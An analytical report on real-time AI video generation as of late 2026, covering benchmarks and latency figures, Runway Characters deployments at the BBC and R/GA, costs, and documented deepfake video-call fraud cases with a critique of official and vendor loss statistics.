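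Few published research models combine such speed with high resolution. In *Ultra Flash*, Huang, Lu and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that streaming models were still limited to low resolutions such as 480p. APT2 and Genie 3 are exceptions, but the description fits much of the academic work. *ABot-World-0* reaches 720p at up to 16 frames per second on a single RTX 5090, a desktop graphics card, but the user waits 1.2 seconds to see the effect of a command. That delay would be awkward in a game but might pass for an ordinary pause in a conversation, if speech recognition and the other stages did not add much more.

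### What was new in March

The table lists the main systems in order of publication. A dash marks a missing figure.

| System | Picture size | Frames per second | Response time | Hardware | Stable duration | Access for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaweed APT, January 2025 | 1,280 × 720 | 24 | Up to 2 s | 8 H100s | 2 s | Research paper |
| APT2, June 2025 | 736 × 416 | 24.8 | 0.16 s | 1 H100 | 1 minute | Research paper |
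| APT2, June 2025 | 1,280 × 720 | 24.2 | 0.17 s | 8 H100s | 1 minute | Research paper |
| StreamDiT, 2025 | 512 × 512 | 16 | 0.48 s between groups of frames | 1 H100 | 5-minute sample | Research paper |
| Genie 3, August 2025 | 720p | 24 | – | – | A few minutes | US subscribers from January 2026 |
| RTFM, October 2025 | – | – | – | 1 H100 | Described as unlimited | Browser demonstration |
| GTC preview, March 2026 | "HD" | – | Under 0.1 s | Vera Rubin | – | None |
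| ABot-World-0, July 2026 | 720p | Up to 16 | 1.2 s | 1 RTX 5090 | Described as unlimited | Research paper |
| GWM Worlds 2, September 2026 | 720p | 24 | – | – | No preset length | Contact form |
| Genie 4, October 2026 | 720p | – | – | – | 2 minutes | Subscribers and developers from November 2026 |
| PixVid, November 2026 | 864 × 480 | 29.4 | 0.03 s | 1 B200 | At least 5 s | Research paper |

None of the earlier HD systems in the table had a published response time under 100 milliseconds before the demonstration. Small game models had already been that fast at much lower resolutions. Lin and colleagues mention GameNGen and MineWorld, which made up to 20 frames per second (one every 50 milliseconds) at around 320 by 240 pixels. The novelty in March was the reported speed at HD resolution.

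Newer chips could account for much of that improvement. APT2 would have needed to run about 1.65 times faster to get below 100 milliseconds at 720p. When Runway moved Characters from H100s to B200s, the chip time for its diffusion step fell by a factor of about 1.6. APT2 might not have gained exactly as much, but a similar speedup would have brought it to about 103 milliseconds on B200s, which are one generation older than Rubin.

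StreamDiT and Genie 3 already let users control a running video with typed prompts. Runway's picture quality may have been better than theirs, especially if the March model was made from Gen-4.5, but Runway published no score to compare. None of the earlier systems in the table had shown the combination of HD pictures, free-form prompts and a first frame in under 100 milliseconds. This combination is a real advance if the model could also sustain real-time playback, but Runway did not disclose the frame rate.

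### What Gen-4.5's ranking measures

Runway reported in December 2025 that Gen-4.5, probably the starting point for the March model, had scored 1,247 points in an independent ranking by Artificial Analysis. For the ranking, people see two videos made from the same prompt by different models and choose the one they prefer.

An Elo score has meaning only in relation to other scores. If model A has score R_A and model B has score R_B, the expected share of comparisons that A wins is

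E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A model with 1,247 points should beat one with 1,147 points in 64 percent of comparisons, and one with 1,227 points in only 53 percent. After each vote, a basic Elo system adjusts the score by

R_A(new) = R_A + K·(S_A − E_A)

where S_A is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the adjustment. A win against a weak model therefore adds less than a win against a strong one. First place can rest on a small advantage, and it lasts only until a better model joins. The December result describes Gen-4.5 at its release and cannot be taken as its standing a year later.

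The score also does not apply to a streaming version of the model. Voters judge finished clips, so a model is not penalized for taking several minutes, and a short clip may end before drift becomes visible. Converting a model for streaming also changes it, and developers may choose a smaller network to reach the necessary speed. *ReGenVC* (2026), a paper on video compression, observes that systems such as StreamDiT reach real-time speed through heavy changes that reduce fidelity. Kodaira and colleagues found that a 30-billion-parameter version of StreamDiT produced much better video than their 4-billion-parameter model, but they ran the smaller one in real time.

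In ByteDance's tests, the effect of conversion depended on video length. On five-second videos, APT2 scored slightly lower than its own unconverted diffusion model for motion and consistency (89.5 against 90.4) and slightly higher for frame quality (66.6 against 66.1). It also produced less movement. On one-minute videos, which the unconverted model had to build by repeatedly extending a clip, APT2 scored higher for both motion and consistency (89.8 against 86.7) and frame quality (62.2 against 60.5). A ranking based on short clips would not have shown this reversal, and it could also fail to show when an excellent clip model becomes a poor streaming model.

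### Benchmarks for long streams

Researchers have begun to measure how video changes over time. *MovieRoll* (2026), a paper on long videos, uses a benchmark called HeliosBench, which defines drift as

d = |q(start) − q(end)|

Here q is a quality score, and the start and end are the first and last 15 percent of the video, or nine seconds each for a one-minute video. A model whose quality falls from 90 to 80 gets a drift score of 10, while one that stays at a poor 40 throughout gets a perfect zero. HeliosBench therefore also reports average quality over the whole video. A face that deteriorates in the middle and recovers before the end may still not affect the drift score.

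Scores from different papers may not be comparable even when the papers use the same benchmark. HeliosBench normally uses one rating from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to score how natural a video looks, but *MovieRoll* uses three ratings from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A difference between two published naturalness scores could come from the judge instead of the video.

*StreamAV-Bench* (2026) tests sound and pictures together. It compares the first 30 seconds of a video with the last 30, and its formula numbers these intervals one and six, which implies three-minute videos. It measures whether the subject's appearance stays consistent and whether sound and picture stay synchronised. Both measures are useful for talking characters, because the lips can gradually fall out of step with the voice while the face remains convincing.

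*SNF-Bench* (2026) tests a setting closer to a video call, because the camera stays still. The benchmark separates unwanted changes in the background from natural movement that should continue. Without that distinction, a model could score well by freezing the whole scene. The tests run for up to 240 seconds, but the benchmark has at most 23 test items at 60 seconds and only four at 240. The prompts also differ between lengths, so a lower score at 240 seconds does not by itself prove that a model's output got worse over time.

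Drift scores do not measure responsiveness, because a recording looks the same however long the system took to react. The developers reported the response times in the table, and they do not all start timing at the same point. Song and colleagues include the wait for a block to collect its commands, whereas APT2's figure covers only the time to make one group of frames. Response times also depend on software. On the same type of chip, the slower model in the PixVid comparison had a median delay of 495 milliseconds in the researchers' optimised setup and 1,091 milliseconds in its official version.

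## How the press read the demonstration and what uses followed

Reporters who covered the March demonstration mostly predicted that the technology would be used for interactive entertainment and for deception that adapts to the victim's responses. By December 2026, Runway's named real-time customers were instead using the less dramatic talking figures of Runway Characters. No named film or advertisement appears to have used live generation, although Runway and NVIDIA had promoted it most heavily for that kind of work.

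### The reports from March and April

New Atlas made the boldest predictions. Its writer hoped for something like the holodeck, the room in *Star Trek* that can simulate any place or person, and for virtual-reality games that generate every frame to suit the player. The writer also feared video "tailored to convince or persuade you", made from pictures of real people and perhaps able to react to a viewer's body language. Because the demonstration needed such a large computer, the writer reasoned that spammers and scammers would have to wait, unlike governments and corporations. The writer overlooked Runway Characters, which Runway was already selling.

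PetaPixel, a photography site, expected live broadcasts with AI characters that respond to events, and games along the lines of Google's Project Genie. It also warned that someone could control an avatar while talking to a victim. This scam requires less of the software than the automatic persuader New Atlas described, because a human does the talking and the model supplies only the appearance. Neither article cited a case of live fraud or quoted anyone by name. PetaPixel attributed its warning about fakes to unnamed "others".

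Interesting Engineering compared the video model to a game engine, which is fair in that both stream continuously. But a game engine draws a character from a stored 3D model, so it avoids the consistency problem that the site also reported.

Several other outlets reused Interesting Engineering's account. PetaPixel took some technical details from it. PhotoWorkout made the same comparison in very similar words, and predicted both benefits for photographers' behind-the-scenes and social media content and "serious deepfake concerns". Schonauer passed on the Interesting Engineering text in the newsletter Pro Photo Daily on 16 April. The next day, Schonauer (2026) ran it again in *What We Learned This Week* under a headline about advertising.

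Adweek covered NVIDIA's sales pitch to advertising agencies at Runway's New York summit. According to a summary in Shopifreaks' *Nvidia pitches ad agencies on real-time AI video* (2026), NVIDIA showed scenes updating as prompts changed, which had previously taken minutes per version. The main customer example was Monks, an agency that had worked with NVIDIA and Runway for two years. NVIDIA has a financial interest in Runway as well as in selling chips, since Fortune (2025) lists it among Runway's investors.

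NewsBytes presented the one-day port of Gen-4.5 as news in March, although its item repeats a statement Runway made on 5 January. RCTV was more careful about timing and wrote that the GTC announcements "didn't change what you can generate today".

These reports are good evidence of what Runway announced and how people reacted, but their predictions about future uses are unreliable because they came from the writers' own speculation or from companies with something to sell.

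### Faster attempts in film and advertising

Richard Kerris of NVIDIA made the fullest case for live generation in his summit talk. In Runway's account, he described film production as a series of stages, from storyboard to wireframe to rough animation, each of which locks in the decisions made in the one before. A director who discovers at step six that step two was wrong has to take the whole thing apart. If new frames appeared as soon as the director gave a new instruction, directors would catch more of these mistakes while they were still easy to correct.

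Streaming could let a director try many more takes in an hour. Suppose a clip lasts 5 seconds and the director needs another 15 to judge it and write the next instruction. If each clip takes two minutes to generate, an attempt takes 140 seconds, and the director can make about 26 an hour. With a streaming model that starts almost at once, an attempt takes 20 seconds, so the director can make 180 an hour and can also abandon a bad take after the first second.

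But a fast clip model offers most of the same benefit. If generation took five seconds instead of two minutes, each attempt would take 25 seconds and the director could make 144 an hour. Instant video would allow only a quarter more, because the director's thinking would already take up most of the time. This may be why quick drafts reached Runway's customers first.

Live generation doesn't necessarily make each attempt cheaper. A clip service can give its chips to another customer while a director thinks. If a live session reserves its own chips, as Runway Characters does, the director also pays for that idle time.

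The best-known advertising example used finished clips. Digiday's *The Rundown* reported that Monks had made a video for the sportswear company Puma with Runway's generative tools. Shopifreaks adds that Monks made the 60-second commercial in 2025, before the GTC demonstration, that it also used Google's Veo, and that AI agents did most of the work from concept to final edit. Monks calls the campaign experimental.

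gen-ai.news' *How Chime Used Runway to Produce Their Latest National TV Spot* (2026) reports a larger practical result from Chime, an American financial technology company that made a television advertisement from photographs of nearly 100 real customers. Chime said it saved $200,000 on a single clip compared with traditional production. The saving came from avoiding a conventional shoot, with its crew, locations and performers, so Chime would have saved as much even if every clip had taken an hour to generate.

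In film, jerrodlew reported that Kathleen Kennedy of Lucasfilm had confirmed at the summit that major productions use Runway. The newsletter lists the uses as budgeting, scheduling, planning and previsualisation (making rough versions of scenes before filming them). Live generation could help previsualisation a great deal, since the pictures don't need to be good enough for a cinema. But the newsletter does not connect Kennedy's remarks with the real-time model. Runway's list of summit speakers also includes executives from Paramount and the games company Electronic Arts, though their appearance there doesn't mean that their companies have adopted Runway's newest technology.

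Consistency is another reason for film-makers to stay with clips. An advertisement or film has to show the same person, clothes and room from several angles, and a streaming model that drifts within one shot will have even more trouble matching the next. At the time of the summit, jerrodlew also reported a new Runway feature that links wide, medium and close-up shots of the same characters and surroundings. That feature is probably more useful to many productions than a faster first frame.

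Runway's own releases in the autumn followed the same pattern. Runway Ads, introduced on 27 October, analyses a customer's most successful advertisements on Meta, Google and TikTok, generates new versions and publishes the ones the customer approves. An advertiser who wants fifty variants by the next morning has little need to watch each one being generated.

### Characters that can converse

Video for a conversation can't be made in advance, because it depends on what the other person says. Runway (2026) launched Characters on 9 March for customer support, training and brand marketing. Developers create a character by supplying one picture and choosing its voice, personality and knowledge. The character can also take actions during the conversation, such as opening a support ticket or accepting an order for an item in stock. Consumers could try ready-made characters in Runway's web app.

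Runway's product page now advertises characters that can join meetings on Zoom, Google Meet and Microsoft Teams and see a user's webcam or shared screen. Part of what New Atlas feared has become an ordinary product feature. But reading someone's body language well enough to manipulate them takes much more than seeing them on a webcam. Runway promotes the feature for tutoring, games and design feedback.

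The most demanding public demonstration took place in July at SIGGRAPH, the leading computer graphics conference. ACM SIGGRAPH's *Watch It Work* (2026) lists Characters among the systems in Real-Time Live!, a session in which teams have six minutes to perform for an audience and a jury. In *Bringing Runway Characters to SIGGRAPH's Biggest Stage*, Retta (2026) interviewed three Runway employees about the performance. They photographed the next year's conference chair on stage and generated a talking character of that person within seconds. They also said the judges had pushed them during rehearsals to prove that the system was spontaneous. Because the photograph was taken on stage, this demonstration is better evidence of live generation than the selected pictures from GTC.

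In the same interview, Katie Lewis of Runway said conversations could last 30 minutes or more without getting worse. That is three times as long as the sessions in the company's published tests. Her colleague Taras Khakhulin said the team was still exploring how users might direct characters through text. The woman in the GTC pictures had appeared to follow typed instructions in March, but that ability had apparently not reached the product four months later.

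### The BBC's gardening expert and R/GA's founder

The BBC provides the clearest example of professional use. Its daily programme *Morning Live* put a Runway character on air for just over six minutes during an AI-themed week. In Runway's *How BBC Studios Brought a Live AI Avatar to Broadcast Television*, Andy Corp, who leads product development at BBC Studios, explains how the team prepared it in about a week. Corp's team had examined interactive avatars six to eight months earlier, but those had not been usable.

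The producers reduced the risk by choosing gardening, where the necessary knowledge is fairly limited and the programme's experts could correct a wrong answer. The presenters also told viewers that the character was AI, and the designers deliberately made it look unlike a human. Viewers sent in the questions, which made the segment a fairer test than a scripted exchange.

Runway advertises the broadcast as six minutes of conversation "with no latency". That can't be literally true, because its own engineers measured a median delay of about two seconds before a character's reply reached the user. Presenters can easily talk over such a pause, and Corp was satisfied with the result. The advertised audience of more than a million is also little evidence about the character, since *Morning Live* draws a large audience every day.

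The advertising agency R/GA used Characters to build an avatar of its founder, Bob Greenberg, for a party celebrating a book about the company. According to Runway, the avatar answered 145 questions in 20 conversations. R/GA had tried another company's avatars two years earlier and found them robotic. This time it needed only one developer of its own, with almost daily help from Runway's staff.

A nephew of Greenberg's asked the avatar who its favourite family member was. It chose Greenberg's late brother Dick, the nephew's father, and spoke about how close the brothers had been. R/GA's creative director, Eli Mavros, said the people there teared up. This is evidence that a generated character can move people who know the real person. The software based the answer on how Greenberg wrote about his brother in the book. Greenberg is alive, and the avatar attributed a statement to him that he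 had not made. That was harmless here but would be less so if someone asked about a business promise or a will.

Runway also reports ten consecutive minutes without a technical failure. A customer-service department would need to know far more than that, including what share of the answers were correct. R/GA still describes the avatar as a prototype but hopes to make it available to all its offices and train it on the company's entire history.

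### Teaching, training, service and games

Less has been published about the other uses. In May, Runway named Silverside and Supersonik as customers alongside the BBC and R/GA, but gave no results for Silverside or Supersonik. It suggested that characters could help train salespeople, doctors and police officers by playing difficult people in realistic conversations. This is sensible, because a trainee can repeat an awkward conversation many times without taking up a colleague's time.

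Runway claimed that a personal tutor who reacts to confusion is "categorically more effective" than a static lesson. It cited no experiment, and comparing the two would not show what video adds, because a text chatbot can also react to confusion. A fair trial would give one group of students the tutor in text, another the same tutor as a voice, and a third the tutor with a face, then test what they remembered a few weeks later. A company considering Characters for customer service could run a similar trial and count how many problems each version solved.

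Runway also proposed game characters that could answer any question about their world, but it did not name a game that uses them. Google's Genie 4 was already available to subscribers, but exploring a generated scene is still different from playing a finished game with rules, goals and saved progress.

The BBC segment shows that a small team can put a live character on television at short notice. But Runway chooses which customer stories to publish, and a company that tried Characters and gave up is unlikely to appear on its website. Neither the BBC story nor the R/GA story compares Characters with a cheaper alternative.

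### What a conversation costs

Runway's list price for Characters is low enough to attract many businesses. A session costs 2 credits to start and 2 more for every six seconds. At one cent a credit, that is about $12 an hour, less than the minimum wage in many American states. A company pays only while someone is talking to the character, which is also available at night. The savings would be large if the character could solve as many problems as a human employee.

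At public rental prices, the chips alone would cost about $10 to $20 per hour of conversation. Runway therefore either pays much less than that, keeps its machines unusually busy, or accepts a loss to attract customers. If it is losing money, the price may not last.

The cost depends far more on the number of separate conversations than on the size of the audience. At the list price, the BBC's six minutes would have cost about $1.20, because the million viewers all watched the same character. A million people talking to their own characters would need a million streams, each on its own four H100s.

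Cost is a serious obstacle for games. If 10,000 players were talking to characters at once, the game would need 40,000 H100s. Ten hours of conversation with one player would cost the publisher $120 at Runway's list price, more than most games sell for. Publishers could limit live characters to a few important scenes or charge by the hour. For now the technology suits broadcasts and short conversations where each minute is valuable, such as sales calls or training exercises.

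Sora, OpenAI's app for making and sharing AI clips, shows that even a very popular video service can be hard to pay for. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that Sora lost roughly $1 million a day and that its daily users fell from a peak of about one million to less than half that. If both figures describe the same period, OpenAI was losing more than $2 a day on each user. Sora's clips were at most 25 seconds long, and it didn't have to reserve chips for live conversations.

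### Actors, crews and artists

Much of what a company saves with generated video would otherwise have been paid to people. gen-ai.news attributes Chime's $200,000 saving to lower spending on crew, locations, post-production and performers. If Chime would have hired a crew without AI, the saving is roughly the income those people missed, but if it would never have paid $200,000 for that clip, nobody lost a job over it.

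Live characters could also affect people whose jobs were not threatened by models that only generate clips, including presenters, support staff and the actors who play patients in medical training. The BBC avoided this problem by adding its character to a programme that still had human presenters and gardening experts, but a programme with a smaller budget might have replaced them with the character.

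When Fortune raised job losses in 2025, Runway's founders answered with a comparison to the printing press, before which only monks and a few other skilled people made books. The comparison leaves out artists' complaint about training data. Fortune (2024) reported that artists had sued Runway, alleging that it copied their work without permission to train its models. Runway had said only that the data for its Gen-3 Alpha model was a proprietary mixture of public and private material. RCTV reported that, during the week of GTC, a bill in the US Senate proposed that training AI on copyrighted works should never count as fair use, the exception that permits some copying without a licence.

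### Whether audiences want it

Sora topped the American App Store soon after its launch, but Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) cites estimates that new downloads fell by 32 percent between November and December 2025, even though most apps do well in December. On 24 March, the week after GTC, AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) reported the closure. Falling demand was probably only one reason, since OpenAI also wanted the computing power for other products.

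Reactions to longer work have been mixed. Business Insider's *I Went to an AI Film Festival* (2026) describes an enthusiastic crowd at Runway's festival in June. The reporter thought many of the films looked as good as human-made ones but found them boring, a problem that faster generation won't fix. In May, the BBC's discussion programme *Question Time* opened with AI versions of Winston Churchill, Mahatma Gandhi, Frida Kahlo and Emmeline Pankhurst to show how persuasive such images can be. The Independent's *BBC Question Time’s AI-generated panel of guests baffles viewers* (2026) reports that the panel confused viewers.

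All three examples involve audiences who watch without taking part, so they may not show how people respond when they can talk back. A reader commenting under the New Atlas article pointed out that a film personalised to one viewer's taste doesn't need near-instant generation, because the viewer can wait for it. Live generation adds something when the audience can change what happens next. People who have tried that seem to like it. Runway's staff said that attendees at SIGGRAPH had their photos taken and then questioned the talking versions of themselves about everything they could think of. But most of them were meeting such a character for the first time, and a better test of demand would be how many people come back for a second conversation once the novelty has worn off.

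## Recorded fraud with live deepfakes

The software that let visitors at SIGGRAPH question a talking copy of themselves could also let a criminal appear as somebody's boss or grandchild. PetaPixel's warning about live scams depends on four claims:

1. Software can produce convincing video of a person who responds during a call.
2. Criminals can get hold of that software.
3. Victims believe that the person on the screen is real.
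4. Criminals take money this way that they could not have taken with phone calls, messages and recorded fakes.

If any of these claims is false, better live video does not lead to more fraud. The claim about extra losses is the hardest to check, because a police report records how much a victim lost but not how much the same criminals would have stolen with a phone call.

Runway accepts much of the argument. Three days after launching Characters, the company published *Building Interactive AI Characters Responsibly*, in which McDowell (2026) points out that an interactive avatar, unlike a recording, can answer questions and overcome objections. McDowell's example is a scammer who poses as a grandchild and responds with emotion. McDowell thought few people would yet believe they were talking to a real person, but expected that to change very quickly.

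### Hong Kong and Singapore before 2026

In January 2024 the British design firm Arup lost HK$200 million (US$26 million) after a video call. A finance employee in Hong Kong had received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain. He then joined a video conference with what looked like the CFO and other colleagues, and made 15 transfers to five bank accounts within a week, according to the South China Morning Post. Fortune (2024) reported that he was suspicious at first but put his doubts aside.

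Baron Chan, a Hong Kong police superintendent, told reporters that the criminals had recorded the deepfakes beforehand and had no dialogue with the victim, so the people on screen could not have answered a question. Chan said the criminals had taken video and audio of the executives from YouTube and imitated their voices. Hong Kong Free Press (2024) published his account in early February, when police had made no arrests. The account doesn't specify whether the criminals swapped faces or generated whole people. Recordings were probably enough because an employee taking orders from several superiors has little reason to speak.

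A romance-fraud ring in Hong Kong is the clearest known case of live altered video. In October 2024 police arrested 27 people over losses of more than HK$360 million (US$46 million). The ring worked from a 4,000-square-foot industrial unit and used software to give its members the faces of attractive women during video calls, according to Lo in *Hong Kong fraudsters use deepfake tech to swindle love-struck men*. University graduates built fake trading platforms, where victims believed they were investing in cryptocurrency. Dark Reading's *Hong Kong Crime Ring Swindles Victims Out of $46M* (2024) describes the deepfakes as real-time and says the criminals also altered their voices. The calls convinced victims in places from Taiwan to Singapore that the women existed, according to CTV News' *Deepfake romance scam raked in US$46 million from men across Asia*.

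These were face swaps, and the task was easier than impersonating a colleague because the victims had never met the woman. Her face had to look real and stay the same, but it did not have to match anyone they knew. RTHK's *'Syndicate used deepfake to defraud through romance'* (2024) reported that the ring had operated for more than a year. Criminals therefore had usable live video by October 2024, well before the GTC demonstration. It is unclear how much of the HK$360 million the ring obtained because of the video, since the messages and fake trading sites also helped to persuade the victims.

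The evidence is less complete for a call that deceived a finance director in Singapore in March 2025. The Singapore Police Force's *Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam* (2025) gives the sequence of events. On 24 March a scammer posing as the company's CFO contacted the director on WhatsApp about a restructuring, and a supposed lawyer stressed secrecy. The next day the director joined a Zoom call with deepfakes of the chief executive and others. On 26 March he sent more than US$499,000 to a local account, and the criminals moved nearly all of it to Hong Kong. They then asked for another US$1.4 million, and he realised he had been talking to impostors. His bank alerted the police, who had secured the whole sum by 28 March.

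The police did not disclose whether the fake executives could respond, or how the criminals had made them. VegOut's *Inside the deepfake Zoom “boardroom” that cost a Singapore businessman S$4.9 million* later described them as "AI-generated avatars". That suggests people generated entirely by software, but the police mentioned only "deepfake technology", which could equally mean face swaps or edited recordings.

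### Cases from 2026

The largest known loss by a single victim in 2026 involved no video. In February, Paolo Molesini, then chairman of the Italian private bank Fideuram, received a WhatsApp request for urgent help with a foreign transaction. It appeared to come from Carlo Messina, chief executive of Fideuram's parent company, Intesa Sanpaolo, and a caller who seemed to be a senior partner at a law firm confirmed it. Molesini believed both and had his finance department arrange the transfers, according to Reuters' *AI Messaging Scam Costs Italy's Top Bank Intesa Millions, Sources Say* (2026).

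The Italian bank Fideuram sent €95 million abroad in a fraud. About €36 million was still missing in September, according to Pro TV's *O bancă italiană, ținta unei fraude de 95 de milioane de euro* (2026), which relays the Reuters report. The criminals used AI to clone the voice of a well-known business lawyer, according to il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026). Molesini later resigned for personal reasons.

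In May, police in Singapore described a far more elaborate scam. A scammer posing as the Secretary to the Cabinet invited the victim to a Zoom meeting with Prime Minister Lawrence Wong about the Strait of Hormuz. The screen also showed Singapore's president, Canada's foreign minister and supposed representatives of the investment company BlackRock. A deepfake of Wong made closing remarks and acknowledged the victim's attendance. A fake lawyer then asked for the money. The Online Citizen's *Singapore police obtain deepfake footage used in S$4.9 million government impersonation scam* (2026) reports that the victim lost at least S$4.9 million (US$3.8 million) and that the scammers seemed to choose business people who had dealt with officials before.

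A greeting to the victim doesn't prove that the call was live, because the criminals knew who was coming and could have recorded it in advance. The police obtained the footage and concluded that they had. The Singapore Police Force's *Footage From Zoom Video Conference Involving Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026) lists speech that did not match the speakers' lips and a distorted background. It also reports that all the speech came through one account instead of the participants' own, which suggests that somebody was playing a finished soundtrack. This is better evidence of a recording than the poor lip movements, which a live system can also produce. Based on the police description, much of the picture was probably existing footage of the officials with false speech added.

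In a third case, American prosecutors announced charges on 5 November against three men over a scheme that took about $129 million from many victims, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026). The department calls AI "super intelligence" because of an order from President Trump, according to Information Age's *CEO deepfakes used to steal $190 million* (2026), whose headline gives the amount in Australian dollars. Authorities arrested the men in Spain and Britain between June and September. Extradition requests are pending, and no court has tested the allegations.

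The group allegedly wrote to accounting staff posing as the chief executive, then arranged a phone or video call. On the call, the men used AI to imitate the executive's voice "and sometimes the image", according to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026). The employee presumably expected answers, so the voice was probably live. It is unknown whether any of the video was live. Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) notes that the Justice Department's announcement does not name the tools. Edelson (2026), in *Fake CEOs, stolen millions*, reports that one suspect showed off a $200,000 computer. Such a machine might be able to generate live video, but nothing published connects it with the calls.

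A person did much of the persuading. *Deepfakes Don’t Wire Money* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a handwritten script that one defendant allegedly used when he played a lawyer. It included an answer for an employee who asked whether any colleagues knew about the deal. In October 2024 the group persuaded an employee at a New York investment bank to authorise a transfer of about $2.85 million, but the bank's back office stopped it. A month later, a bank in Rhode Island lost about $2.68 million to the same method. Information Age reports larger losses at a hospital system in Missouri ($4.8 million) and a British financial technology company ($11.6 million).

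The most lucrative scheme of the year mostly used real video. The FBI's *North Korean Hackers Use Secretly Recorded Webcam Library of 900+ Tech Workers* (2026), an alert of 12 November, describes a campaign that stole more than $400 million in cryptocurrency over 18 months. The hackers take over a victim's messaging account, invite the victim's contacts to a fake video meeting and play secretly recorded webcam footage of the victim. Because the recording can't hold a conversation, the hackers pretend the sound is faulty and send written instructions for fixing it. Following the instructions installs malicious software.

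The same hackers have begun making deepfakes of well-known people in the industry from public photos and videos. The FBI says these only need to pass as webcam video, but that the campaign still relies "overwhelmingly" on genuine recordings. *The 6 stages of FaceStealer* (Matthews, 2026) described the footage correctly, but The Hacker News' *FBI Says North Korean Hackers Stole Over $400 Million in Crypto* (2026) put "Deepfake Video Calls" in its headline. A tally of deepfake fraud based on such headlines would include $400 million from a scheme that used few deepfakes.

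### What the official figures count

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects victims' reports of online crime. The AI section of its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses. PPC Land reports 1,008,597 complaints and $20.9 billion in losses for all online crime in 2025. AI-related complaints therefore made up 2.2 percent of complaints and 4.3 percent of losses.

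The next table sets the AI-linked losses beside the FBI's totals for some of the main types of crime.

| Type of crime | All reported losses | Losses in AI-linked complaints | AI-linked share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical or customer support | $2.1 billion | $19 million | 0.9% |
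| Romance and other confidence fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
| Employment fraud | $363 million | $13 million | 3.5% |

Business email compromise, in which criminals pose as an executive or supplier to redirect a payment, is the closest category to the Arup case. The table does not separate video from text or voice, or live calls from recordings. Investment fraud accounts for 71 percent of the AI-linked losses, and in that category the FBI describes both fake videos of celebrities and executives and chat software that can write thousands of different conversations. Even if live video had caused all the AI-linked losses from business email compromise and romance fraud, those losses would be only about 0.2 percent of all reported losses.

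The most direct sign of live manipulation in the FBI's report comes from job interviews, where employers noticed that an applicant's lips did not quite match the voice, or that a cough had no matching movement on screen. The FBI suspects the voices were altered. It says the impostors mainly want access to a company's computers, so a count of money lost will understate the harm.

IC3's figures depend on what victims notice and report. A man who sends money to a woman he met online may never learn that software changed her face. Hong Kong police broke up the romance ring with a raid and arrests, which gave them evidence a victim would not have. The ring's reported losses were more than twice the AI-linked romance fraud losses IC3 recorded for all of 2025, although IC3 might have classed some of the ring's losses as investment fraud. IC3's figures could also be too high. A victim of the North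 Korean scheme could easily report a deepfake after seeing a genuine recording, and the count might include complaints about bogus funds that only claimed to trade with AI.

The FBI notes that investment fraud cost more than $8 billion in total and infers that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. That may well be true, but the gap between this total and the losses reported as involving AI does not prove it. Some of the remaining fraud surely involved AI that nobody noticed, but some involved no AI at all. The report also cannot show a trend, because IC3 did not record AI as a separate label in 2023 or 2024, and its figures end before the GTC demonstration.

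Singapore publishes figures for a narrower crime, the impersonation of government officials. VegOut, citing the police's annual brief, reports that these scams rose from 1,504 cases in 2024 to 3,363 in 2025, with losses of about S$242.9 million, while total scam losses fell. But the category includes ordinary phone calls, so the increase could have happened without any deepfakes.

### Figures from security companies

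Companies that sell protection against deepfakes publish much higher numbers. *Deepfake Financial Fraud* (2026), by the face-recognition software seller CaraComp, reports that criminals stole €95 million from Fideuram with "fake voice and video". CaraComp took the story from FinanceX Magazine. The sum is correct, but the original Reuters report, based on two people close to the matter, describes a written message and a phone call, with no video. The supposed video is the reason CaraComp uses the theft as an example of why "a face on a video call" proves nothing.

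CaraComp also repeats a survey finding that 62 percent of organisations faced a deepfake attack within a year. It took the figure from a roundup by Keepnet Labs, another security company, rather than from the survey itself. The roundup also gives 41 percent for attacks with fake audio and 35 percent for fake video.

Even an accurate figure of 62 percent would be compatible with very few attacks. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, and each has a 1 in 5,000 chance of receiving a suspected fake during the year. The probability that at least one of them receives one is

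1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^5,000 ≈ 0.63

If every company were like this, 63 percent of them could truthfully report an attack, although the average employee would see one only every 5,000 years. The survey figure counts a company that ignored one odd voice message the same as one that lost millions. It also depends on how well employees recognise fakes, and it rises when someone mistakes a bad connection for a fake.

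Another of CaraComp's figures is a 77 percent "victim loss rate" for cloned voices. The rate depends on who counts as a victim. If the count excludes people who hung up at once, most of the rest will naturally have lost money. CaraComp also repeats an estimate that fakes make up 6.5 percent of fraud attempts worldwide. No organisation records every attempt, so the estimate must come from a smaller group, perhaps one company's customers, and may not apply to anyone else.

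### Would live video add to the losses?

Criminals already had simpler methods that worked. A message and a cloned voice were enough at Fideuram, and the North Korean hackers had a perfect likeness in stolen webcam footage, so they didn't need to generate one. Often the criminal doesn't have to look like a particular person. In October, IANS's *Hyderabad Police cautions citizens against digital arrest fraud* (2026) reported that a 72-year-old Indian woman had lost 22 million rupees after a video call from someone posing as a federal investigator, who showed her a fake arrest warrant. Rediff's *Delhi Police Uncovers Rs 71 Lakh 'Digital Arrest' Cyber Fraud* (2026) describes a similar impersonation that cost a woman in Delhi 7.1 million rupees and led to three arrests. Neither victim had met the supposed officers before, and neither report mentions AI.

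The GTC demonstration changed very little for criminals in March 2026, because they had no access to the model and did not need it for their existing schemes.

Live video would help criminals get around the limits of these methods. The Arup and Singapore criminals had to stage meetings in which the victim mostly listened. The North Korean hackers had to invent a sound fault because their recordings could not reply. A character that answered questions would make these workarounds unnecessary and let criminals approach people who expect a normal conversation, such as a close colleague or a relative. It would also fool a victim who said something unexpected to check that the other person was listening.

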